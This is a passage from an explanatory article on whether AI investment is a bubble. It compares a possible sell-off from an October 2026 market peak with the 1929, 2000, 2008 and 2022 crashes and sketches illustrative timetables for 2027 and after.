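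Paul Krugman points out in the same conversation that an important sign of earlier bubbles is missing. In the late 1990s, bars showed financial news instead of sports, and during the housing boom there were television shows about reselling houses. Krugman doesn't see a similar obsession with AI investments among the American public, though there may be one in South Korea. *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by OpenMarkets that calls the AI bubble "unique in recent history in its size, scope, and risk". If that is right, earlier crashes are a worse guide than usual to this one.

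### What would each comparison predict for 2027?

The comparisons lead to different, testable predictions. The dates below apply each earlier crash's timetable, starting from the S&P 500's record high on October 6, 2026. They are illustrations, because no two crashes have followed the same timetable.

A repeat of 1929 would bring a rally into the spring of 2027, then much deeper losses as banks failed and the economy shrank. Widespread bank failures would be strong evidence for this comparison, but a rally alone would not, because the other three comparisons also allow for one.

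If the sell-off follows the course of the 2000 crash, 2027 would resemble 2001. Cloud companies would cut orders, chipmakers' sales would fall, several neoclouds would go bankrupt, and there would probably be a mild recession. Share prices would not reach their low until about April 2029. Analysts expect spending to rise in 2027, so cuts that large would be easy to see.

Americans now have more of their wealth in shares than they did in 2000, which could make the recession worse. The Economist estimated that a fall comparable to the dot-com bust would cut household wealth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP, according to The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*. Furman expects a smaller effect because households didn't increase their spending much when shares rose.

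If this sell-off follows the 2008 timetable, the equivalent of Lehman's failure would come in September 2027 and the stock market low in March 2028. Before then, lenders would start to refuse debt that agencies rate as safe, and sound companies outside AI would struggle to borrow. Defaults by CoreWeave and a few data-center developers would fit the 2000 crash as well as the 2008 one.

Only the 2022 comparison puts the low within 2027, around July, with a new record in the autumn of 2028. That recovery would require inflation to slow and the hyperscalers' profits to hold up, and neoclouds could still fail before it was complete. Furman estimated that the S&P 500 would fall 25% if an AI bubble burst, the same as in 2022. He thought a 35% fall was possible and a 50% fall, about the size of the one after 2000, very unlikely.
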